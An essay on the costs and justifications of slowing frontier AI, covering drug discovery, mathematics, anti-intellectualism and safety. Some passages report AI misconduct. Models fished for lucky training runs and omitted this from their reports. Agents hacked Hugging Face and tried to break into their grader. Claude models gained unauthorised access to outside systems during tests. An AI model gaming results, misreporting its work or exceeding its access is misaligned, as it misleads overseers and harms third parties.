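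A protein's shape does not show whether a drug is safe, and drug development still takes years after the computing is done. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It had a candidate in about 18 months. More than four years later, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Patients on the most effective dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is promising, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, and a trial that short can't show whether patients live longer.

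All three systems are specialised, so a limit on training the most capable general-purpose models would leave them mostly unaffected, although a crude cap on all large-scale computing might not. Opponents of slowing frontier AI therefore can't count everything AI has done for science as what the world would lose. They need to show what general-purpose models contribute beyond what specialised systems do.

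Their case rests largely on predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* replies by comparing AI with earlier computers, which spread through offices for years before economists could find much effect on productivity. The comparison is a good reason to expect the benefits later than the companies promise, but American productivity did pick up in the late 1990s, so the comparison is a weaker reason to doubt that the benefits will come.

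### More papers, but more progress?

Even if AI helps scientists write more papers, science may not advance faster. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish producing research from making progress, by which they mean breakthroughs in understanding. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Yet scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades rated those of the 1980s about as important as those of the 1910s. The share of prizes that went to work less than 20 years old fell from about 90% in 1970 to about 50% by 2015.

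Each of these measures has flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Prizes now go to older work, which might mean that breakthroughs have become rarer, or only that committees take longer to recognise them. Science now fairly clearly makes less progress per researcher and per dollar, but it is much less clear that total progress has slowed.

Their explanation is that scientists can read only so much. When more papers appear than anyone can follow, readers fall back on already famous ones, and new ideas are easily lost. Universities make this worse by rewarding the number of papers. Using AI to write even more of them wouldn't help, because the limit is how much scientists can read. It could also spread errors, since many scientists can run an AI tool but can't spot its mistakes. One review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no tool that was useful in a clinic.

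They also worry that accurate prediction could replace explanation. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding small circles to their orbits, but improving accuracy by adding more circles would never have shown them that the planets orbit the Sun. In a modern example, researchers trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it learned to predict orbits without learning the law of gravity.

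A commenter on the essay objected that it describes AI like the language models of July 2025, while the companies are talking about much more powerful future systems. The objection is fair, and by autumn AI had solved problems whose solutions were clearly more than extra papers. But the argument about attention may apply even more strongly to good results, which also compete for readers. That argument does not support slowing frontier AI, because existing models can already write more papers than anyone can read. The remedy is to change what universities and funders reward, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

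The largest study of AI's effect on scientists partly supports their worry. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its labels closely matched those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Their teams were smaller, averaging 2 junior scientists instead of 2.9.

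Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by mapping each paper to a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a range 4.63% narrower than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on a popular topic without building on each other's work. The range most likely narrowed because AI works best on topics with plenty of data, so scientists who use it work on those topics.

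The 4.63% narrowing is the difference between AI papers and other papers, not a decline across science as a whole. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the effect on all of science would so far be tiny. Hao and colleagues accept that the study can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of scientist who chooses to use it. Most of the AI papers used older, more limited forms of AI, and the study left out mathematics and computer science. It is decent evidence that what helps a scientist's career may not help their field, but poor evidence about what frontier models will do.

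More recent data also showed more activity than progress. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed papers on arXiv, the website where many scientists post their work before publication. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Individual papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and the rate of errors in mathematical theorems had not fallen since 2022. The analysis dates from June, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, so the results for mathematics, at least, would probably be different now.

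In laboratory sciences, AI may have shifted the delay to testing hypotheses. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google sells AI tools to scientists, so the finding that the tools alone are not enough is more persuasive than the estimate of hours saved.

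### Can AI do the research itself?

AI would have a much larger effect on science if it could carry out whole projects without people. Companies are trying hardest to achieve this in AI research, because a system that improved AI could speed up its own development. A year's delay now might then mean losing much more than a year of progress later.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this using two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got the research questions, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the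 results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including reading the literature, fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after 5. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them the work wasn't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

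Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already argued that AI might slow science, took part in the study. But the scores were not close to acceptance, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

In October, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a test by the research group Epoch AI that relied less on opinion. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would improve on a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's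 improvement, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating of this kind, so it may depend on the task or model. Where it happens, a person has to check everything, which uses up much of the time AI was supposed to save.

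AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis and fail at a conference paper in the same season, probably because success is more clearly defined for a proof. An agent can keep trying to prove a theorem until the proof checker Lean accepts the result. On an open-ended question, it has to decide which experiment would be convincing and when to give up on an idea, and no program can check whether it chose well. Much of biology and medicine involves open-ended questions like these, and the experiments take longer.

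Developers have already replaced the models in both tests. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better in Epoch AI's test, though they had probably seen the human method in training and still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye stress how quickly the scores have risen over the past year. Their results are good evidence that AI could not run research alone in 2026, but a bad basis for a policy meant to last ten years.

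### What would a one-year slowdown cost?

Pancreatic cancer killed about 467,000 people worldwide in 2022, according to the International Agency for Research on Cancer. Suppose a new drug would prevent a fifth of deaths among the patients who get it, and half of all patients eventually do. It would then save 467,000 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 47,000 lives a year. Suppose also that people would find the drug in 2033 on their own but in 2028 with AI, and that trials and approval take seven years either way. Patients would get the drug in 2035 instead of 2040, so AI would save about 234,000 lives over those five years.

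The total of 234,000 additional deaths assumes that researchers do without AI altogether. A one-year slowdown would move the discovery to 2029 and the drug to 2036, so it would lead to at most 47,000 additional deaths. Even a very long pause would lead to no more than 234,000, because people would find the drug by 2033 without AI.

A one-year delay in discovering a drug still delays its arrival to patients by a year, even though testing takes seven years. Faster discovery doesn't shorten the trials, which limits how much time AI can save. The trials mainly affect when the harm from a slowdown occurs. In this example, nobody would die because of the slowdown until 2035, since the drugs that reach patients before then would already be in testing.

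A slowdown does less harm if the drug would have had to wait anyway. If hospitals have no room for a new trial until six months after the 2028 discovery, finding the drug a year later delays the trial by only six months. The backlogs researchers report suggest that such waits are common. Similarly, if a factory can't open until 2036 anyway, the year's delay wouldn't postpone production at all. But if production increases gradually, every stage of the increase would happen a year later, and patients would still lose a full year of benefit in the end.

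The most uncertain number is the share of progress that depends on frontier models. If a specialised system or an existing model can find the drug, slowing frontier AI does not delay it. If there is a one-in-four chance that the discovery has to wait for a stronger general-purpose model, the expected number of deaths from the slowdown is a quarter of the maximum. The expected number is *L* × *f* × (*s* − *w*), where *L* is the number of lives the drug saves each year, *f* the chance that the discovery depends on a stronger frontier model, *s* the length of the slowdown in years and *w* the number of years the drug would have waited anyway. If *w* is longer than *s*, the slowdown causes no deaths.

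| Chance that the drug needs a stronger frontier model | Time it would have waited anyway | Average delay from a one-year slowdown | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 12 months | 47,000 |
| 100% | 6 months | 6 months | 23,000 |
| 25% | None | 3 months | 12,000 |
| 25% | 6 months | 6 weeks | 6,000 |
| 0% | Any | None | 0 |

All of these inputs except the number of deaths are invented, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. The example also covers only one disease, while a general slowdown would affect all of them. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year slowdown meant that treatments able to prevent 1% of those deaths arrived a year later, 600,000 more people would die, before counting any catastrophe the slowdown might help prevent. Supporters of a general slowdown can't dismiss a figure like that by pointing out that AI companies exaggerate.

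By the same arithmetic, governments could reduce the number of lives lost to delay by shortening drug trials. In the example, making the trials a year shorter would save exactly as many lives as finding the drug a year earlier. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI could pay for more trial places and faster approvals, and would have good reason to do so even if it did not slow AI.

### Theorems can wait longer than patients

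Very little of this applies to pure mathematics. A theorem proved in 2029 instead of 2028 is just as true, and nobody's health depends on having it a year earlier. Some people would be sorry to wait, and a few would die without learning the answer to a question they had worked on all their lives. That loss is real, but much smaller than that of a patient who dies before a treatment is ready.

Mathematics eventually becomes useful, sometimes in medicine, as with the faster MRI scans that Tao cites. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to break signals into frequencies, but the speedup is far too small for anyone to adopt the new method. Aaronson still has no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once people understood all 372 papers.

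If the uses of new theorems depend on people understanding the ideas, delaying those theorems may do little harm. Experts who need several years to absorb the October results would not be ready for the next few hundred, so new theorems would wait to be used, just as drugs wait for trials. Delay would do more harm if AI could also find the applications itself, because a forecaster or a patient could then benefit without anyone understanding the mathematics, as people in the path of a hurricane already do.

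The harm from slowing AI therefore depends heavily on the measure. A limit on training general-purpose models could delay a cancer drug, so its supporters should explain to cancer patients why that risk is justified. An agreement to leave certain famous problems to people would not delay the drug, so its opponents can't fairly cite those patients against it. Measures between these two are harder to judge. For example, a ban on AI throughout mathematics would also cover the methods behind medical scanners, and limiting the ban to pure mathematics would require someone to decide where pure mathematics ends.

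## Is it anti-intellectual to slow AI for the sake of human researchers?

Reserving a few famous problems in pure mathematics for people would probably not cost any patient a cure. Someone could still object that it would leave everyone ignorant of the answers for longer, and that people who say they love knowledge should be the last to ask for this. The accusation of anti-intellectualism grows out of that objection. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

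1. Intellectual life aims at truth. Those who pursue it deserve support because they find things out.
2. In some fields, AI now finds truths years or decades before people would.
3. Slowing AI so that people can make those discoveries keeps everyone from the truths in the meantime.
4. Anyone who accepts that price for the researchers' sake values the seekers above what they seek.
5. To value the seekers above what they seek is to disregard the purpose of intellectual life, and that is anti-intellectual.

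The argument appeals to an ideal most researchers share, that finding something out matters more than who finds it out. It doesn't depend on cures or money, so it would apply even to a theorem that nobody ever used.

Nobody prominent appears to have made this argument explicitly. Saunders comes close, seeing no good reason to hold machines back so that people can go on doing mathematics, but doesn't use the term "anti-intellectual". The five steps are a reconstruction from several other writers' arguments.

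### Writers who come close

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász doesn't want to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working, and he calls banning AI from mathematics for that reason "a form of Luddism". He compares it to a coachman telling the first motorists that the real goal of travel is the journey. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, he asks what could justify excluding a route to a discovery that would benefit the public. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI, but who prefer to run the experiments themselves because of what they would learn. He argues that if mathematicians' problems have no value for the wider public, it is unclear why anyone should pursue them. If the problems do have value, shutting out AI goes against the public good.

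The dilemma leaves out that a problem can be valuable to the public mainly because of what people learn by working on it, just as school experiments are worth doing although the teacher knows the results. Juhász would answer that people can learn by studying a machine's proof. They can, but Gowers's boyhood struggle with cubes and the trial with Turkish students both suggest that people learn less when they don't struggle with the problem themselves.

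Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind also supports the idea that truth comes first. In his reply to the medallists on Proofs and Prompts, he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Nature is full of things we don't fully understand, and mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. Nguyen points out that finding longitude at sea was once a major scientific problem, with large rewards for solving it. Today anyone can get the answer from a satellite receiver, and nobody misses the old skill.

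But a sailor can do without the understanding only because other people have it. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, as relativity predicts, and positions would soon be wrong by kilometres if engineers didn't know to correct for this. Sailors also had a practical use for the number alone, while someone who wonders why the prime numbers behave as they do gets much less from a certificate that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

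Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, relies on Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the effects of an event that people see and those they don't. When a boy breaks a shop window, everyone sees the glazier earn money, but nobody sees what the shopkeeper would have bought instead. Similarly, people can easily see a mathematician lose a problem to AI, but even experts can't foresee most of what AI will add to mathematics. This is a real bias, and it leads people to underestimate what would be lost by slowing AI. However, some losses from fast AI are just as hard to see, such as the ideas lost when a student decides not to study mathematics.

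Cowen mainly thinks the medallists complained too early. He doesn't accuse anyone of being anti-intellectual, and he rejects the most cynical readings of the medallists' declaration. He also finds it disturbing that future economists may no longer carry their field's basic ideas in their heads.

Joshua Gans (2026) is more sceptical about the value of searching for a solution. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, he argues that people had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for so long that any benefits from trying should already have arrived. He also recalls that nobody wrote an open letter in 2002, when Grigori Perelman solved another of the Millennium Prize Problems. Gans thinks the announcement in September should have been celebrated just as a human solution would have been.

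The claim about benefits is doubtful, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were still developing new methods by working on the problem in the 2020s. The comparison with Perelman is harder to dismiss, because his papers were also difficult to read. But he lectured on the proof and answered experts' questions, and within about four years several teams had written it out in full. He had also solved only one problem, so other mathematicians had time to absorb it, whereas OpenAI released 372 results in a day.

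Some writers do accuse people of fearing knowledge, but they aren't accusing the mathematicians. An essay on the website Human Progress is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments everywhere to outlaw the development of superhuman AI. It compares him to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose characters discover terrible truths they would have been better off not knowing, and calls Yudkowsky's proposals "anti-Enlightenment policies". The comparison doesn't work for someone who wants to protect human research, because a mathematician who asks for more time to prove a conjecture badly wants to know whether it is true.

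### Hofstadter and Rigney

The historian Richard Hofstadter gave the term much of its modern meaning in *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life* (1963). He avoided a strict definition, but thought the attitudes he described all shared "a resentment and suspicion of the life of the mind" and of the people who represent it, along with a tendency to play down its value.

Hofstadter distinguished intellect from intelligence. Intelligence, in his sense, is the practical pursuit of clear and limited goals, setting aside any question that doesn't help to reach them. Intellect is the side of the mind that wonders, criticises and imagines, and it includes asking whether the goals are worth having. He argued that Americans admired intelligence but distrusted intellect. They made a hero of the inventor Thomas Edison, while Josiah Willard Gibbs, who laid the theoretical foundations of physical chemistry,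 taught at Yale for 32 years in near obscurity.

Much of what AI companies have done in mathematics looks like intelligence in this sense. OpenAI gave its model thousands of open problems and published the answers, often before anyone could say what the proofs meant. In Hofstadter's terms, the medallists are defending intellect, and so is anyone who asks for a delay so that people can work out why a result holds.

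In his 1991 article *Three Kinds of Anti-Intellectualism*, the sociologist Daniel Rigney sorted Hofstadter's examples into three kinds. Religious anti-rationalism is the view that reason is cold, or a threat to faith. Populist anti-elitism is resentment of educated people as a privileged class. Unreflective instrumentalism is the dismissal of any thinking that seems unlikely to bring a practical benefit fairly soon, an attitude Rigney associated with business.

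Reserving problems for people doesn't match any of these kinds of anti-intellectualism. Its supporters don't oppose reason, they want to help an educated elite, and they value thought that may never have a practical use. Populist anti-elitism is easier to find among their critics. The online commenter who dismissed the idea of "a jobs program for nerds" came much closer to it than any mathematician has.

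Critics could also accuse the AI companies of unreflective instrumentalism. A company that uses a famous conjecture as a benchmark values it as a way to measure a model, and has no further use for it once the model succeeds. This is instrumental, and it also seems unreflective if nobody at the company asks what mathematicians had hoped to learn from the problem.

This accusation fits the race for benchmarks better than it fits the people taking part in it. Rigney was thinking of people who see no point in pure thought, and a company that spends millions of dollars proving a theorem with no practical use is at least not neglecting pure mathematics. OpenAI took advice from mathematicians before its October release. Alpöge and Nguyen are mathematicians themselves, and Nguyen has clearly reflected on the subject, whatever one thinks of his conclusions.

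Both definitions may favor researchers too much, though. Hofstadter and Rigney were describing hostility to intellectuals, so a measure designed to help intellectuals passes their tests almost automatically. Suppose Europe's scribes had persuaded its rulers to ban the printing press in 1460. They would have done great damage to learning without resenting it. A fair test also has to cover the intellectual life of people outside the profession, such as a student in a town without a university who learns mathematics from an AI model, or an amateur who wants to know the answer.

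### What intellectual life aims at

The argument that slowing AI is anti-intellectual starts from the claim that intellectual life aims at truth. This could mean that the goal is to record as many truths as possible, that the goal is for people to understand them, or that what matters is the practice of looking for them. Whether slowing AI is anti-intellectual depends on which of these is right.

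If the aim of research is to record truths, then slowing AI is anti-intellectual, because a certified proof this year is better than the same proof in 20 years, whoever finds it. But few people hold this view of research. A computer could record millions of new truths overnight by adding random numbers, without enriching anyone's intellectual life. People want answers to questions they care about, and often they want to know the reasons too. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Bessis draws a similar contrast between "official math", a system for deriving theorems from axioms, and "secret math", the mental techniques people use to create and extend it.

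Still, knowing that something is true has some value even if we don't know why. For the problem-solvers whose attitude Gowers defends, a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would answer a question they cared about, even if they would rather have answered it themselves.

If the aim is for people to understand a proof, keeping AI away from the problem helps only when people would need longer to digest the machine's proof than the time AI saves in finding it. Suppose AI could prove a conjecture in 2027, while people working alone would prove it in 2047 and understand their own proof from the start. If people need eight years to digest the machine's proof, they will understand it in 2035, so restraint would delay their understanding by 12 years. If they need 30 years, or if so many people leave the field that nobody ever does the work, restraint would bring understanding sooner.

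For a single result, the head start will often be longer, as experts had worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by mid-October. It may not be when hundreds of results arrive at once, because the same few experts have to digest them all. If universities adapt as Litt hopes, someone who cares about understanding should usually want the machine's proof early and spend the effort on getting people to digest it.

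The case for restraint is stronger if what matters is the practice of inquiry. The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing gave the classic statement of this view in 1778. He wrote that if God offered him all truth in one hand, and in the other only the constant striving for truth, with the certainty that he would always err, he would choose the striving. Hofstadter also thought that an intellectual finds more meaning in seeking the truth than in possessing it. First Things' *Mathematics After AI* describes a similar view in the work of Ennio De Giorgi, an Italian mathematician and devout Catholic. De Giorgi valued mathematics as a form of the love of wisdom, which requires humility and friendship. In 1994 he warned that this value disappears when people treat mathematics as a "little machine where one pushes the problem and immediately gets the solution".

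On this view, a world where machines supply the answers might contain less intellectual life than the world of 2025, and protecting the practice would be the opposite of anti-intellectual. But inquiry is an attempt to find something out, so a person who wants to know whether a conjecture is true has an obvious reason to look at the answer when it becomes available. Researchers who kept themselves busy by making sure that nobody could answer their questions would be a lot like Suits's Utopians, who outlawed their computers so that they would have something to do.

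Lessing was also choosing only for himself. In 1492, about 40 years after Gutenberg began printing, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes*, which urged monks to keep copying books by hand. He thought copying kept them from idleness and fixed the text in their minds. But he didn't ask printers to stop, and he had the book itself printed. A mathematician can value proving theorems without AI in the same way, and nobody else has to know less as a result.

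### Withholding knowledge or declining to hurry

The charge also assumes that slowing AI keeps truths from people, which could mean hiding an answer someone already has or not rushing to get one.

In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia worked out how to solve certain cubic equations, and he kept the method secret because mathematicians of the time could win money and posts in public contests. He eventually told Gerolamo Cardano, who promised not to publish it but did so in 1545, after learning that Scipione del Ferro had found a method earlier. People can still argue about the broken promise, but hardly anyone wishes the method had stayed secret, since work on cubic equations soon led to the complex numbers that physicists and engineers use today. If OpenAI proved a famous conjecture and withheld the proof for 20 years so that professors could try it themselves, it would be fair to call that anti-intellectual,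 because OpenAI would be hiding knowledge for their benefit as Tartaglia hid it for his own.

Delaying a proof for a few months to write it up properly is different. Mathematicians routinely hold back a proof while they check it, and readers get a better paper as a result.

When nobody has run a model on a problem, there is no answer to hide. We often choose not to speed up discoveries. The National Science Foundation, for example, turned down about four in five applicants for research grants in 2025. Some of them would surely have discovered something, but it would be strange to say that the agency had withheld those discoveries. Taking a weekend off isn't anti-intellectual either, so intellectual life doesn't require us to find every truth as soon as possible.

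Declining to hurry can still be wrong if the reason is bad. A funder who rejects the most promising proposal on a question because of the applicant's nationality shows contempt for the subject as well as the applicant, even though no answer exists yet for the funder to hide. Someone who wants people to make a discovery before AI does therefore has to explain why it matters that people make it. Wanting somebody to understand the discovery is a good reason, while wanting a professor to get the credit is a much weaker one.

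It also matters whose research the restraint affects. Mathematicians who choose not to use AI limit only their own work. A law against asking a model to prove theorems would stop everyone who wants to do so, including some serious mathematicians. Idrissi asks models to prove things and sees no good reason to let them prove a minor lemma but not a paper's main theorem. A limit on training new models is less intrusive, since everyone could still ask existing models anything, but it would affect researchers in every field.

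### Are researchers protecting their own profession?

A cruder accusation is that researchers talk about understanding when they really want to keep their jobs and status. Juhász thinks many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs, which he shares, with the purpose of mathematics.

In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers because they have the most at stake personally, while the public had mostly heard from Fields medallists, AI companies and established professors. AI is unlikely to put a Fields medallist out of work, but it is more of a threat to their prestige, which comes from doing things that hardly anyone else could do.

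Some mathematicians think their profession has no right to complain, because it always rewarded results. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes this case in a reply to the medallists that appeared alongside Nguyen's on Proofs and Prompts. He entirely agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but departments count papers, and hiring committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. He finds it strange that mathematicians spent decades building institutions that reward output and now blame machines for producing it well. In his view, the 25 Fields medallists wasted a great chance to push for different rewards.

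In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) says the story of a community devoted to shared understanding is a fairy tale. He argues that explaining a proof may earn applause, but proving something first can lead to a job. He asks colleagues when they last applied for a grant to find a more digestible proof of a known theorem. He describes an eminent mathematician who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction suggested by an AI model, for fear that someone else would ask the model the same question. He writes of the companies: "We defined our priorities. AI serves them better than we can."

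Gans makes a similar point about the Millennium Prizes. He suggests that if mathematicians valued the journey, they could have used the money to pay people to work on the problems instead of offering it for solutions. This isn't quite fair, because the prize was never for the answer alone. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards it only after the solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Zibrowius's evidence about jobs and grants is harder to rebut.

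In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026), a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, objects to another of the medallists' claims, that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". He gives the examples of Karen Uhlenbeck and Julia Robinson. When Uhlenbeck looked for a job around 1970, she was told that people did not hire women. In 2019 she became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Berkeley kept Robinson from teaching mathematics for 35 years, citing a rule against employing relatives, and gave her a post only after the National Academy of Sciences had elected her.

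These critics show that the medallists described their profession as mathematicians would like it to be, but not that understanding is unimportant or that people can safely lose it. Doğan and Zibrowius both want mathematicians to change what they reward, and Zibrowius ends by suggesting that the old priorities were wrong. Mathematicians can say without contradiction that rewarding solutions was a tolerable way to reward understanding until 2026 but no longer is.

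The criticism does count against restraint that only preserves the profession as it is. If a department reserved posts for people who avoid AI but still hired whoever had proved the most theorems, it would be protecting people who compete to prove theorems first from a faster competitor. Pachter's examples also suggest that the profession has wasted a lot of talent, and some of the people it would once have turned away may now be able to learn and do research with AI. Cowen observes that mathematicians are free to give pay and promotions to colleagues who fill gaps in understanding. This is harder than he makes it sound, because a department that changes alone may lose students and standing to those that don't.

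Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false. A doctors' union that opposes longer shifts is protecting its members, but it may also be right about the danger to patients. AI companies have interests too, and Nguyen works for one. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him, and he hopes readers won't dismiss his views because of this connection.

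People's self-interest also doesn't reliably predict their views. Weinberg (2026), in *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy*, quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, who spent decades learning to write journal papers and now believes AI can produce most of them within hours. Weisberg is delighted, because he thinks writing papers was always "a goofy way of making a living" and philosophers now have a chance to do something better. Language models removed one of the main motivations for Gowers's research group, but he still didn't sign the medallists' declaration.

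### Mathematicians and other displaced workers

Even if researchers are sincere, it is reasonable to ask why they should get special treatment. According to Human Progress, US senator Josh Hawley has advocated banning self-driving cars to protect drivers' jobs. Many people would consider that bad policy, but few would call it anti-intellectual. If slowing AI for mathematicians is objectionable for the same reason, the problem is favouritism towards one group of workers, which has little to do with the aims of intellectual life.

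Harris gives one reason to treat mathematicians differently. In Boston Review, he cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré's description of mathematics as a "free creative art" and calls research one of the few remaining examples of unalienated labour, meaning work that people direct themselves and can see as their own. This explains why losing it hurts so much. But a lorry driver who never had such a job might wonder why society should protect the most enjoyable work first.

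Drivers and mathematicians have the same claim to income and retraining if machines take their work. Any further claim for mathematicians has to rest on what they do for everyone else, such as teaching and recognizing when a machine has gone wrong. That would justify paying to keep enough of them, which is a much smaller intervention than slowing AI so that each one can carry on as before.

The original Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, mostly objected to employers using machinery to cut wages and get round apprenticeship rules, not to the machinery itself. Juhász's coachman wants travellers to stay out of cars, but most mathematicians who signed a statement in 2026 were complaining, like the Luddites, about how the owners used the machines.

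### Which proposals deserve the charge?

The charge of anti-intellectualism does not apply to the two statements with the most signatures, because neither proposes to slow AI. Asking for a readable account before a company announces a result is not anti-intellectual either, since people learn the same result slightly later and understand it better.

Personal refusal to use AI is mostly not anti-intellectual either, even when the language is fierce. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) places Weinreich at one extreme of the debate for demanding "total opposition to artificial mathematics", but Weinreich's proposals for departments would let colleagues go on using AI. Tasmin accepts slower progress, but refuses mainly because of a moral objection to helping the AI companies, so Tasmin isn't simply valuing the seekers above the truth. The idea of publishing faulty mathematics to spoil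 the companies' models is much harder to defend, and anyone who cares about the life of the mind should reject it, whatever they think of AI.

An agreement to leave certain open problems to people is a borderline case. I would not call it anti-intellectual if it ended after a few years and the people working on the problems published what they learned along the way, because everyone could then benefit from the wait. It would be anti-intellectual if it had no end date and served mainly to decide who got the credit, as would withholding a finished proof for decades.

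The charge of anti-intellectualism is strongest against slowing frontier AI as a whole purely for the sake of human researchers. This would deny better tools to biologists, students and curious amateurs who never agreed to wait, to protect something that matters mainly to a much smaller group. The slowdown need not be motivated by hostility to learning, so it would not be anti-intellectual in Hofstadter's sense. But it would disregard other people's inquiries, so it would be hard to justify even to someone who highly values human research.

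## Do safety and social risks justify slowing?

Protecting human research is, on its own, a weak reason to slow frontier AI as a whole. Most people who want a general slowdown care more about safety or the effects on society. Enforcement is a separate question, so we can assume for now that every developer would comply. Even then, the delay would have downsides, and its benefits might not outweigh them.

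### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading company paused. The signatories gave social reasons as well as safety ones, asking whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs and risk losing control of civilisation.

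Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to make dangerous AI safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is a good point about laboratory research, but it is weaker for laws and public institutions, which could have made use of six months whatever the models were like.

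In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The 2023 proposal set a minimum length for its pause but no clear test for ending it. The 2025 ban has no end date and would lift only when both conditions were met, so it could last for decades.

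*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives a fuller argument for limits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and that a system with only one or two of these properties can be extremely useful and still stay under human control. He wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Under his proposal, developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited "Tool AI" would get legal protection.

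If Aguirre is right that tools can deliver most of the medical and scientific benefits, a slowdown would do much less harm than its opponents fear. AlphaFold, a specialised system, supports this view. But the mathematics of 2026 counts against it, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from general-purpose agents working on their own for days, which is very close to the combination Aguirre wants to prevent.

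### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

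Other developers had milder incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

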